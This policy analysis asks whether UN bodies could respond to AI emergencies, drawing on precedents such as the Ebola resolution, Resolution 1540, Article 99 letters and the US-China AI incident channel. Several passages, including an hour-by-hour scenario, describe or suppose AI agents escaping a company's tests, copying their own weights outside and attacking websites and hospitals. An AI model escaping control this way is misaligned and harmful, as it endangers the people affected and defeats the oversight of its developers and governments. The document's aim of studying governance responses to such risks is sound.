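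The affected governments' consent also mattered. Three presidents had asked the UN for help, so no one could accuse the Council of interfering in their countries. The response cost other governments money and caused them some inconvenience, but it did not require any of them to give up a source of power.

### How AI compares

AI has produced worrying incidents but not yet an emergency that most people can see. A health worker could tell the Council about patients dying outside his clinic, but nobody could see damage from the agent that got into the Australian government website. France's September meeting shows that smaller incidents can get the Council's attention, but it doesn't show that members can agree on a text about them.

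Waiting for a more obvious emergency would be risky. The Council adopted its Ebola resolution about six months after Guinea confirmed the outbreak, and its first COVID-19 resolution more than three months after the declaration of a pandemic. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted five days. If AI agents ever spread between countries in a way that threatens many lives, the Council's past pace on health crises would be far too slow.

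A resolution on AI would also be hard to limit to a defined region. Ebola's victims lived mainly in three neighbouring countries, where the UN already had staff, but an escaped AI agent would not have to stay in one region. A resolution could focus instead on the places where companies build frontier AI, but these are mainly in the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council. Making the text more specific could therefore make agreement on AI harder, although it made agreement on climate change easier.

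No technical body does for AI what the WHO does for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, countries have a legal duty to tell the WHO about outbreaks that might become international emergencies. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the WHO had a plan, and the Council could simply urge governments to follow it. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has no emergency staff, and governments and companies have no duty to report AI incidents to it.

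Having such a body might not be enough. Opponents of the climate draft used the UN climate talks as a reason to keep the Council out, and Russia already prefers that other UN bodies handle AI. The 2014 resolution avoided a similar rivalry by leaving medical decisions to the WHO and asking governments for planes, clinics and open borders. Sponsors of an AI resolution would need to divide the work just as clearly.

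Blame is probably the most immediate obstacle. In 2014 Sierra Leone's foreign minister could say that Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries", but an American company built the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Council could leave out the names of companies and countries, as it left out the WHO in 2020, but everybody would know which incident had prompted the text. The United States might accept that if it thought the next escaped agent was likely to be Chinese. China could make the same calculation in reverse.

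During the Ebola outbreak, the Council asked countries not to isolate the affected states. Governments that report an outbreak risk losing trade and visitors, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. AI companies and their home governments have a similar reason to hide incidents, since disclosure can bring lawsuits, lost customers or accusations from a rival. A Council text on AI could help by encouraging early reporting and asking governments not to treat every report as proof of hostile intent.

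The comparison between epidemics and AI fails most clearly on governments' interests. No permanent member wanted Ebola to spread or earned money from it, but the United States and China both want more powerful AI for their economies and armed forces. Stopping an epidemic serves nearly everyone's interests, while a permanent member could lose its lead if AI development slowed.

The Council's language reflected commercial interests even on health. The 2021 resolution calls for fair access to vaccines, but it also refers three times to the need to maintain incentives for developing new health products. Governments that host AI companies have much more to protect, because those companies make the technology that might itself get out of control, whereas drug companies were making the remedy for COVID-19.

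An agent that has already escaped is more like a pathogen, because the company that built it normally wants to stop it too. Members might agree to help each other trace and shut down such agents long before they agree to limit the development of new ones. Even this help could require a company to show foreign investigators how its model works, which is a much bigger concession than sharing Ebola case counts.

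## What could the Council order, and would the permanent members allow it?

The Security Council could legally order every country to make its AI companies report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and guard against biological misuse. It gave every country similar orders about terrorism in 2001 and about weapons of mass destruction in 2004. But the companies that build the most capable AI are mainly in the United States and China, and either government could veto an order it disliked. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other directly about AI incidents. That agreement could make a Council decision easier to reach, or give them a reason not to seek one.

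### What the Council can order

Under Article 40 of the Charter, the Council can call for provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse while members decide what to do. These measures don't affect anyone's "rights, claims, or position", so a government could make a company stop a test and keep its records without admitting fault. The Council must take account of any failure to comply, which can lead to sanctions. But provisional measures can be slow to work. In July 1987 the Council demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq under Articles 39 and 40, and Iran took a year to accept it.

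Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It mentions cutting economic relations and "means of communication". The drafters were thinking of telegraphs and radio, but the words also fit internet connections. In the Tadić case, the appeals judges held that the listed measures are only examples and that the Council could create a criminal court under this article. For AI, the Council could order countries to freeze a company's money or to stop selling it chips and renting it computing power. Such sanctions put pressure on people who could change their behaviour, so they are better suited to a government that shelters a reckless developer than to a company that is already trying to shut down its escaped agents.

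Under Article 29 the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, such as the commission that inspected Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. It may also be able to do this without facing a veto. In September 1959 the Council voted ten to one to create a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against it, but the Council's president ruled that creating the body was a procedural decision, so the veto did not apply. The Soviet Union called this illegal, and the Council has created its more powerful bodies through resolutions that a permanent member could veto. A small working group on AI that only collected information might still pass as the Laos subcommittee did, if nine members were willing to argue that creating it was procedural.

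### Two resolutions that made rules for everyone

Chapter VII orders used to concern particular countries or conflicts. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, applied to every country and had no end date. It required states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and tighten border controls. Many of its rules on financing came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then, so the Council made parts of an optional treaty binding on every state.

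Each state had 90 days to report to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. By mid-2003 every UN member had submitted at least one report. But the resolution doesn't define terrorism, and some governments used their new laws against political opponents. An AI resolution that required countries to suppress "dangerous AI" without defining it could be abused in the same way.

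The Council followed the same approach in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The existing treaties mainly restrained governments, and many countries had no adequate laws against private smugglers. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the result as a binding obligation on all states to legislate, which the Council imposed unanimously under Chapter VII. It works in four steps:

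1. States may not help non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use such weapons.
3. They must control related materials by keeping track of them, storing them securely, policing borders and licensing exports.
4. They must report on all this to a committee of the Council, with a first report due within six months.

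The 1540 Committee also consists of all fifteen Council members. A small group of experts compares each country's reports and published laws with what the resolution requires, and records the results in a table called a matrix. The committee connects governments that need help, such as training for customs officers, with others that offer it. It visits a country only by invitation and can't punish anyone. The Council created it for two years but has kept extending its mandate, which now runs until November 2032.

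Countries have complied slowly. First reports were due in October 2004, but only 129 of the 191 members had sent one by April 2006. By 2016, 176 of 193 had. These reports are better evidence of laws than of enforcement. Controls on biological materials have tended to lag behind those on nuclear materials, which is a bad sign for an AI resolution that would depend partly on biosecurity.

### Is the Council allowed to make laws?

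Several governments objected to Resolution 1540 because they thought the Council was acting as a legislature. In an open debate six days before the vote, India warned that this could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan argued that a body of fifteen states, five of them with nuclear weapons and a veto, was not representative enough to make such rules, but it still voted for the resolution.

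The objection is serious because states normally choose which treaties to join. The Charter makes the Council responsible for dealing with threats to peace and doesn't mention a general power to make law. Supporters can reply that Article 41 doesn't limit measures to one country, and that all members agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Practice now favours the supporters, since nearly every government has reported under both resolutions. In 2014 the Council used the same power again to require countries to prosecute people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups.

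Governments probably tolerated Resolution 1540 partly because it left them free to write their own laws. An AI resolution would need the same flexibility, but it would still meet more resistance than 1540 did. The General Assembly has already set up a panel and a forum for AI in which every country takes part, so a Council order could look like an attempt by a few powers to take over.

### What an AI version could require

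In 2025, Morocco suggested an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI, which is the clearest proposal a government has made to the Council. Dario Amodei asked in September 2026 for a ban on using AI for biological weapons and for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). A resolution could contain both, although he spoke of agreements between countries rather than a Council order.

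Part of this may not need a new resolution. Resolution 1540 already covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon, since it bans the weapon however he makes it. It also defines "related materials" to include technology that is on a country's own control lists and could be used to design such weapons. A government could therefore add certain AI models to its list now, and the 1540 Committee could encourage others to do the same.

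Loss of control is harder to cover, because the resolution's prohibitions concern people who want weapons. Its rules on tracking and securing materials are a better template, since they also apply to lawful laboratories and factories. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. An AI agent that copied its own weights to outside computers would also be much harder to shut down.

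Here is what such a resolution could plausibly require, and how far outsiders could check compliance:

| Duty on states | What outsiders could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pass laws on frontier AI | Whether the laws exist | Whether officials enforce them |
| Make companies report serious incidents, including those in tests | Whether reports arrive and match victims' records | Incidents that only the company noticed |
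| Make companies secure model weights | Security arrangements, if companies admit auditors | Thefts that nobody detected |
| Prevent AI from helping with biological weapons | How public models answer test questions; whether DNA suppliers screen orders | Models used only inside a company; open models with their safeguards removed |
| Limit the training of more capable models | Where large data centres are and how much power they use | What the computers are doing |

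Model weights are harder to account for than nuclear material. An inspector can detect stolen uranium because the owner has less of it, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Auditors could examine locks, passwords and access records, but they could never prove that no copy exists.

Biological controls are easier to test, at least where someone has to turn AI advice into a physical substance. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. A government could repeat that experiment every year to see whether its rules were working. It wouldn't need to look inside an AI model, so requiring these controls might be the best duty to start with, though it would do nothing about escaped agents.

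For escaped agents, incident reporting is the most useful duty the Council could impose, even though outsiders can't check it fully. A resolution could require each government with frontier developers to empower a national authority to demand companies' records, and to warn affected countries within a fixed number of hours. A simple event could trigger the duty, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission. Victims would sometimes expose a company that didn't report an incident, but a reporting duty that relied on them to notice intrusions would often fail.

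### Why the United States and China would hesitate

When the permanent members voted for Resolutions 1373 and 1540, they were mostly asking other countries to change. Resolution 1540 placed no limits on their own nuclear arsenals. A strict AI resolution would instead require the United States and China to impose costs on their most valuable companies, while most other countries would have little to regulate.

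The United States drafted both earlier resolutions, so it has no principled objection to using the Council this way, but its current government objects to doing so for AI. At the November 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Biological weapons may be an exception. Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on them, using AI to verify compliance. A resolution limited to biological misuse would serve that aim and put the same duty on Chinese developers as on American ones.

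China is more favourable to UN rules, and its own government already regulates algorithms and requires labels on AI-generated content, as The Indian Express notes. It also bargains over texts. In negotiating Resolution 1540, it had a reference to intercepting suspicious shipments removed, then voted in favour. It would probably ask for an AI resolution to include a provision on fair access to technology, since it objects strongly to American chip restrictions. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a provision. Inspections could be a problem for both countries, because an inspector who learns enough to verify a model's safety may also learn how to copy it.

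A resolution is still possible, because a permanent member can abstain instead of vetoing it. But Washington and Beijing would find it easiest to let through one that requires the least of their companies.

### Ways around a veto

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions about it under Chapter VI. If Australia and the United States had a formal dispute over the OpenAI agent, there would be a good argument that the United States could not vote on whether to investigate.

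The rule doesn't apply to binding measures under Chapter VII, or to a general resolution on AI that settles no dispute. A government can also try to avoid the rule by claiming that it faces only a "situation" and not a dispute. Members have largely ignored the rule for decades. The last clear example of a member following it was in 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann. In February 2022 Russia used its veto to block a draft resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

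The General Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The Assembly adopted this rule in April 2022, on a proposal from Liechtenstein, and first used it after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly can't overturn a veto, but in the debate other members can tell the country that cast it what they think. There is no debate if the sponsors drop their draft because they expect a veto, so supporters of an AI resolution would have to call a vote they knew they would lose, as Ireland and Niger did over climate change.

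A third route is the Uniting for Peace procedure, which the Assembly created in 1950 when the Soviet Union was blocking the Council over Korea. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures. Either nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and the permanent members cannot veto the call. The Council called such a session two days after Russia's veto in February 2022. The Assembly then demanded by 141 votes to five that Russia withdraw its troops, but Russia ignored the demand.

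The Assembly has sometimes achieved more through this procedure. After Britain and France vetoed Council drafts on the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force, which Egypt allowed onto its territory. Governments could conceivably cooperate in this way after an AI accident. If AI agents were spreading between countries, the Assembly could recommend that governments find and disconnect the computers running them, and most governments would want to do so anyway. But a recommendation would be almost useless against a government determined to let a dangerous training run continue.

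### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States ended on 25 September 2026, two days after the Council heard from the AI companies. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text uses AI, although Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

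China's commerce ministry said the first session had already taken place by then, Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. That gives it senior leaders but also puts it close to the dispute over chips. On 16 November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres.

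Bessent described the dialogue on 10 November as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

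Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would probably prompt a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the two governments might not report an agent that escaped but did little damage, even though such near misses are valuable warnings.

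In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

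Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as meaning that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The second version would allow machines to start smaller attacks on their own, and neither version would cover a civilian company whose AI agents escape.

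United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned.

### Does the channel replace the Council?

The two governments with most of the frontier developers arguably don't need thirteen other Council members to exchange warnings. In private, they can talk faster and share secrets they would never show to a committee. A private channel also lets them avoid a public argument about blame, like the one that delayed the Council's first resolution on COVID-19. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can currently bear. If so, asking for a Council resolution as well could put those results at risk.

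Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends keeping the dialogue separate from any international regulation. It proposes regular exchanges between technical experts. Limits on releasing models would come later, if at all, once the two sides trust each other more. This is sensible advice for getting engineers to talk openly, since they would say less if they thought anything they admitted might end up in a draft resolution.

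But a bilateral channel does little for other countries. Australia was the victim of an American company's agent, and the September announcement gives it no right to a warning. The channel also can't require governments to regulate their companies, and it depends on politics in Washington, whereas a Council resolution stays in force when a president leaves office. The two countries held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

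The dialogue could also produce the definitions a resolution would need. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent has said later talks could deal with uncontrollable AI agents and with cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state actors. Resolution 1540 already deals with non-state actors and biological weapons, so a shared American and Chinese position could become the core of a Council text. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, also wants loss of control on the dialogue's agenda. It argues that the speed of AI development and the recent incidents make the timing of the talks critical, and it sees signs that both governments might be open to the subject.

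The Council has a good precedent for turning a bilateral deal into an order. On 14 September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Council made it binding less than two weeks later, with all fifteen members in favour. The two powers had quarrelled over Syria for years, but once they agreed on the details, the other members had little reason to object. But that plan put duties on a third country, while an AI deal would put them mainly on the two countries that negotiated it.

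China might like to take the dialogue in that direction. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and said the UN should have a central role. The United States, which rejects global governance, has described it only as an exchange between two countries. While the US holds that position, the dialogue is more likely to lead to a Council request that all governments share warnings than to binding limits on AI development.

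## Could the Secretary-General use Article 99 in an AI emergency?

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General could write to the Security Council about an AI emergency, and the Council's president would then have to call a meeting, possibly within hours. But he might not hear about the emergency in time, because no AI company or government has a duty to tell him. The Council could also meet and take no action.

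### How Article 99 works

Article 99 is a single sentence that allows the Secretary-General to "bring to the attention of the Security Council any matter which ...".

Article 99 gives the Secretary-General broad discretion. He needs only an honest opinion that a danger might develop, whereas the Council has to find that a threat exists before it can order sanctions. He could bring the Council a case in which an escaped AI agent hadn't yet hurt anyone if he thought it might lead one country to attack another, but he wouldn't have to.

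The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary-General makes up his mind. He doesn't need any government's permission.
2. He writes to the Council's president, normally in a letter that the UN publishes.
3. The president "shall call a meeting", under rule 3 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure. The rule sets no deadline.
4. Members adopt the agenda, a procedural step that nobody can veto, and then hear him. They have no duty to adopt a text.

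The Procedure of the UN Security Council notes that any Council member can also make the president call a meeting. A state outside the Council can do the same. Article 99 would therefore be most useful if no government wanted to be the one to accuse the United States or China.

### Letters, briefings and phone calls

Guterres has spoken to the Council about AI several times without using Article 99. In December 2024, he thanked the United States for convening the meeting and warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyse essential services" (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*). In November 2026, he told members that they had a special responsibility to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising the world, El Balad reported. He spoke as a guest at meetings that a member had called, and he did not ask the Council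 to deal with a particular incident.

Secretaries-general also give warnings in private. They can raise a problem at their monthly lunch with Council members or phone the Council's president. In 2002 Kofi Annan's spokesman said that "it's a phone call and not a formal letter any more".

A private warning is easier to ignore. In March 1976 Kurt Waldheim sent the Council's president an unpublished letter about the civil war in Lebanon and avoided citing Article 99. The New York Times suggested that he avoided it because Arab governments opposed bringing in the UN and citing Article 99 would have forced a formal meeting. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year.

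Regular warnings have not lasted either. In November 2010 Britain started briefings at which the head of the UN's political department could raise any situation that worried the Secretariat. Several Council members and some of the countries under discussion objected, and the briefings ended after December 2013, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019). A regular briefing on AI incidents would often concern American and Chinese companies, so the United States and China, which both have vetoes, could raise the same objections.

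### Four uses, or more than a hundred

JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts four formal and explicit uses of the article. According to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, other counts exceed one hundred because they include cases where a secretary-general raised a danger on his own initiative without citing the article.

Even Secretaries-General have given unreliable accounts of when they invoked Article 99. Trygve Lie said he had invoked it over Korea in 1950, although he had only addressed a meeting that the United States had requested. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar called his 1989 letter on Lebanon his first use of the article, then wrote in his memoirs that he had used the procedure on two other occasions. Of the letters in the four cases usually counted as invocations, only the one on Gaza cites Article 99 by number.

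| Case | From letter to meeting | What the Council did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1960 | Same day | Authorised military assistance the next day | The UN operation lasted four years |
| American hostages in Tehran, 1979 | Two days | Called unanimously for their release, nine days after the letter | Iran held them until January 1981 |
| Civil war in Lebanon, 1989 | Same day | Issued a statement calling for a ceasefire | Arab governments arranged a ceasefire the following month |
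| Gaza, 2023 | Two days | Voted on a ceasefire draft, which the United States vetoed | The war continued |

All four crises were already in the news when the Secretary-General wrote. Iran, for example, had been holding the hostages for three weeks. Secretaries-General have therefore used Article 99 mainly to push the Council to act on something it already knew about. In an AI emergency, the Secretary-General might have to tell members something most of them had not heard and could not see for themselves.

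### Congo, July 1960

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within days its soldiers mutinied, Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent, and the mining province of Katanga declared independence. The Congolese leaders asked the UN for military help.

On 13 July Dag Hammarskjöld wrote to the Council's president and suggested a meeting at 8.30 that evening. At the meeting he cited Article 99 and told the Soviet representative that he had acted on his own initiative, not on behalf of the Congolese government. In the early hours of 14 July the Council called on Belgium to withdraw and authorised Hammarskjöld to provide military assistance. Eight members voted in favour and none against, with Britain, France and China abstaining. The first UN soldiers arrived the next day, and the force eventually grew to almost 20,000.

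The Council acted so fast because the host government wanted help, both superpowers voted in favour, and Hammarskjöld had a plan he could carry out himself. He also had a trusted official, Ralph Bunche, in the country.

The agreement soon broke down. By September the Soviet Union blamed Hammarskjöld for helping to bring down Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, and demanded that three people replace the Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash a year later, on his way to ceasefire talks over Katanga.

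### Gaza, December 2023

Guterres sent his letter on 6 December 2023, two months after Hamas and other armed groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel. By then, Israel's military operation had reportedly killed more than 15,000 people in Gaza and displaced about 80 per cent of the population. He wrote that he expected public order to "completely break down soon" and appealed for a humanitarian ceasefire (United Nations, 2023).

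After four failed attempts, the Council had already adopted one resolution on the war, which called for pauses in the fighting, according to the United Nations' *Guterres urges Security Council to act over Israel-Palestine crisis*. The letter was meant to increase the pressure. The United Arab Emirates had been working on a ceasefire draft and now circulated it to the other members.

On 8 December thirteen Council members voted for the draft, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it. Israel's foreign minister had already called Guterres's time in office a danger to world peace. Four days after the veto, the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, and many governments praised Guterres for his letter. The Council did not demand a ceasefire until March 2024, when the United States abstained.

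The letter got Guterres a meeting in two days but did not change the US position. An appeal about AI would have a better chance if the Secretary-General asked for something the developer's home government also wanted, such as help finding escaped AI agents.

### An AI emergency, hour by hour

Take again the case of agents that escape from a company's test and disrupt hospitals in several countries. Suppose that the company is American, and that one of the governments affected suspects a hostile neighbour and threatens to retaliate. If everyone cooperated, events might go like this:

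| Hours after the escape | Step | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The company notices | Its monitoring fails, or it thinks the agents are still contained |
| 18 | It tells the American government | Its lawyers want to investigate first |
| 30 | A government tells the Secretary-General | Nobody has to |
| 54 | His advisers confirm the main facts | The company won't share its records |
| 60 | He sends the letter | A permanent member asks him to wait |
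| 68 | The Council meets | Meetings on Tehran and Gaza took two days to arrange |
| 76 | The Council adopts a text | Members argue about blame, or one vetoes |

The times for the last two steps are based on the Congo crisis, and the earlier ones are optimistic guesses. Even so, the Council would take just over three days to act. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted five days. If the Council took as long after the letter as it did in the Tehran hostage crisis, its text would come eleven and a half days after the escape.

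The Secretary-General would most likely hear from a government whose hospitals were under attack, since it would have the most to gain from outside help. But that government would know only that someone had broken into its computers. The company and perhaps the American government would know that the intruders were AI agents, and both would have reasons to keep quiet.

The Secretary-General's staff could compare the company's records with the victims' to see whether the same agents appeared in both, and ask the UN's Scientific Panel to help interpret the evidence. They could also ask the company whether the agents were its own. A yes would be good evidence, because few companies would falsely admit to attacking hospitals. If the company refused to answer, he could still write to the Council, but he would have to say how uncertain he was.

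In the letter he could ask members to:

- call on all governments to trace the agents and disconnect the computers running them;
- urge the United States to make the company share the technical details that others need to recognise the agents;
- ask governments not to retaliate until they know who or what was responsible.

The request not to retaliate would probably be the most valuable, because it needs no technical knowledge and preventing a mistaken war is the Council's job. Engineers can share technical details by telephone in minutes, so they shouldn't wait for the Council.

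### The duty nobody has

The biggest gap in this timetable is that no one is required to notify the UN. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier AI to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have two days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither set of rules requires anyone to forward these reports to the UN.

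Governments have closed a similar gap before. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and any states that may be affected "forthwith". An equivalent for AI would be even more useful, because an escaped agent wouldn't release anything like radiation for neighbouring countries to detect.

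The Secretary-General would also need people who could receive and understand such a notification. The UN's 24-hour crisis centre mainly follows conflicts, disasters and the safety of UN staff. Governments would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report. In September 2026 Guterres asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need "additional measures", according to Business Standard, but he gave no threshold.

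Companies might report sooner if they could do so confidentially. A partial precedent dates from 1958, when Hammarskjöld had a representative in Jordan during a regional crisis. The United Nations' *Article 99*, a legal record of how the UN has applied the Charter, explains that the representative's reports would stay private unless the situation called for publication. It also notes that Hammarskjöld mentioned the possibility of invoking Article 99. An AI company could report to the Secretary-General on similar terms, knowing that he might go public if it failed to contain the danger.

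### The emergency platform that governments cut back

*Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's September 2021 plan for reforming the UN, suggested an "Emergency Platform" as another way to respond to crises that affect much of the world at once. Stimson Center (2024) connects the idea to calls for the UN to do more to coordinate aid after shocks such as COVID-19.

The Secretary-General gave the details of the platform in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (March 2023). It would be a set of procedures rather than a permanent body. When a crisis came, he would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts, and ask each for specific commitments. Agencies would agree in advance on which specialists to lend. The platform would run for a limited time, and he would report on it to the General Assembly.

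Guterres wanted the Assembly to give him standing authority to convene the platform "automatically". He would still decide whether to convene it, after consulting the Assembly's president, the countries concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it.

His written list of possible shocks includes biological accidents and attacks, large-scale disruption in cyberspace and "unforeseen risks", but not AI by name. An AI disaster could still qualify, because the platform was meant for any type of crisis. It would have been useful for bringing AI companies and governments together, which the Council can do only by inviting guests. But the proposal defines a complex global shock as an event with severe consequences for "a significant proportion of the global population".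 The July attack fell far short of that, and by the time an escaped agent had done that much damage, the best chance to stop it might have passed.

Governments generally liked the idea when they first discussed it but asked who would pay, what would trigger it and whether it would duplicate other bodies. The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) kept very little of it. Action 54(a) of the pact commits the UN to "consider approaches" to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States", so the Secretary-General got no standing authority. Officials set up an internal task team, wrote a short paper on existing mechanisms and planned to consult governments in the last quarter of 2025.

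The Secretary-General can still improvise a response. In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. He could set up a similar group for AI, but he would have to find the experts and persuade the companies to cooperate while the emergency was under way.

### When should he raise the alarm?

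There seems to be no prominent proposal to use Article 99 for AI. During the 2026 selection process, governments and others asked each of the six candidates then running for Secretary-General how they might be more active, including through Article 99, but the question was general. The nearest AI proposals are for new treaties and institutions. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for a UN framework convention on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and for a study of whether the UN should have an agency for it. A new convention or agency would take years to set up, whereas the Secretary-General already has Article 99.

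A false alarm from the Secretary-General could do damage. If he blamed the wrong company or country, he might encourage the retaliation he wanted to prevent, and governments would take his next warning less seriously. He could reduce this risk by describing what was known without assigning blame.

Defying a permanent member can harm a Secretary-General even more. After Lie supported the UN's intervention in Korea, the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment and refused to deal with him when the General Assembly extended his term. Hammarskjöld lost Soviet cooperation over the Congo. Today the pressure would probably be financial too. In April 2026 the United States owed $2.04 billion of the $2.80 billion in unpaid contributions to the UN's regular budget, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). The United States paid $725 million in September,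 but a Secretary-General who publicly embarrassed an American AI company would risk losing the rest.

Not invoking Article 99 also has drawbacks. Ban Ki-moon did not use it in the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, and UN experts later said that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died. An internal UN review recommended "more regular and explicit use" of the power. A formal letter might not have saved those people, since the Council was reluctant to discuss Sri Lanka at all, but members would have had to refuse in public.

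For most AI incidents, a private call to the company's home government is the better first step, because it has little downside and that government may be able to stop the company within hours. The Secretary-General should write to the Council if the agents have crossed borders, someone outside the company has confirmed it, and either the home government won't help or another country is threatening to retaliate. The July attack didn't meet that standard, but the imagined attack on hospitals would. In that case, waiting for complete proof would be riskier than being partly wrong.

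Guterres has less to fear from a permanent member than his successor will, because he is about to leave office. Once he leaves, it may be unclear who can invoke Article 99. The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council can't agree on a candidate (Massoud 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). After Hammarskjöld died in September 1961, the UN had no Secretary-General for more than six weeks.

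## Why did cyber norms go through the General Assembly, and should AI follow?

Governments developed the UN's norms on cyber security through the General Assembly because every state has a seat there, no state has a veto, and few wanted the Security Council to make such rules. They took 17 years to get from the first resolution to a list of eleven voluntary norms, which they often cite but sometimes break. Governments are already taking military AI through the Assembly too. The Assembly could adapt some of the cyber norms to loss of control of AI fairly quickly, but those norms address what governments do, and an escaped AI agent may belong to a company.

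### From a Russian draft to a permanent forum

In 1998 Russia brought the subject to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and includes all member states. Russia was interested in a treaty to restrict "information weapons". The United States saw no need for one and suspected that some governments would use it to justify censorship. That December the Assembly adopted a much milder text, Resolution 53/70, without a vote. It mainly asked states for their views.

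The Assembly later passed the subject to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, small groups of officials who met in private and could issue a report only if all of them agreed. Each of the Council's permanent members had an expert in every group and could therefore block a report, as could any other country with a seat. From 2019 the Assembly also used open-ended working groups, which any member state could join.

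| Body | States taking part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2004–2005 | 15 | No report |
| Expert group, 2009–2010 | 15 | A short report asking for more dialogue on norms |
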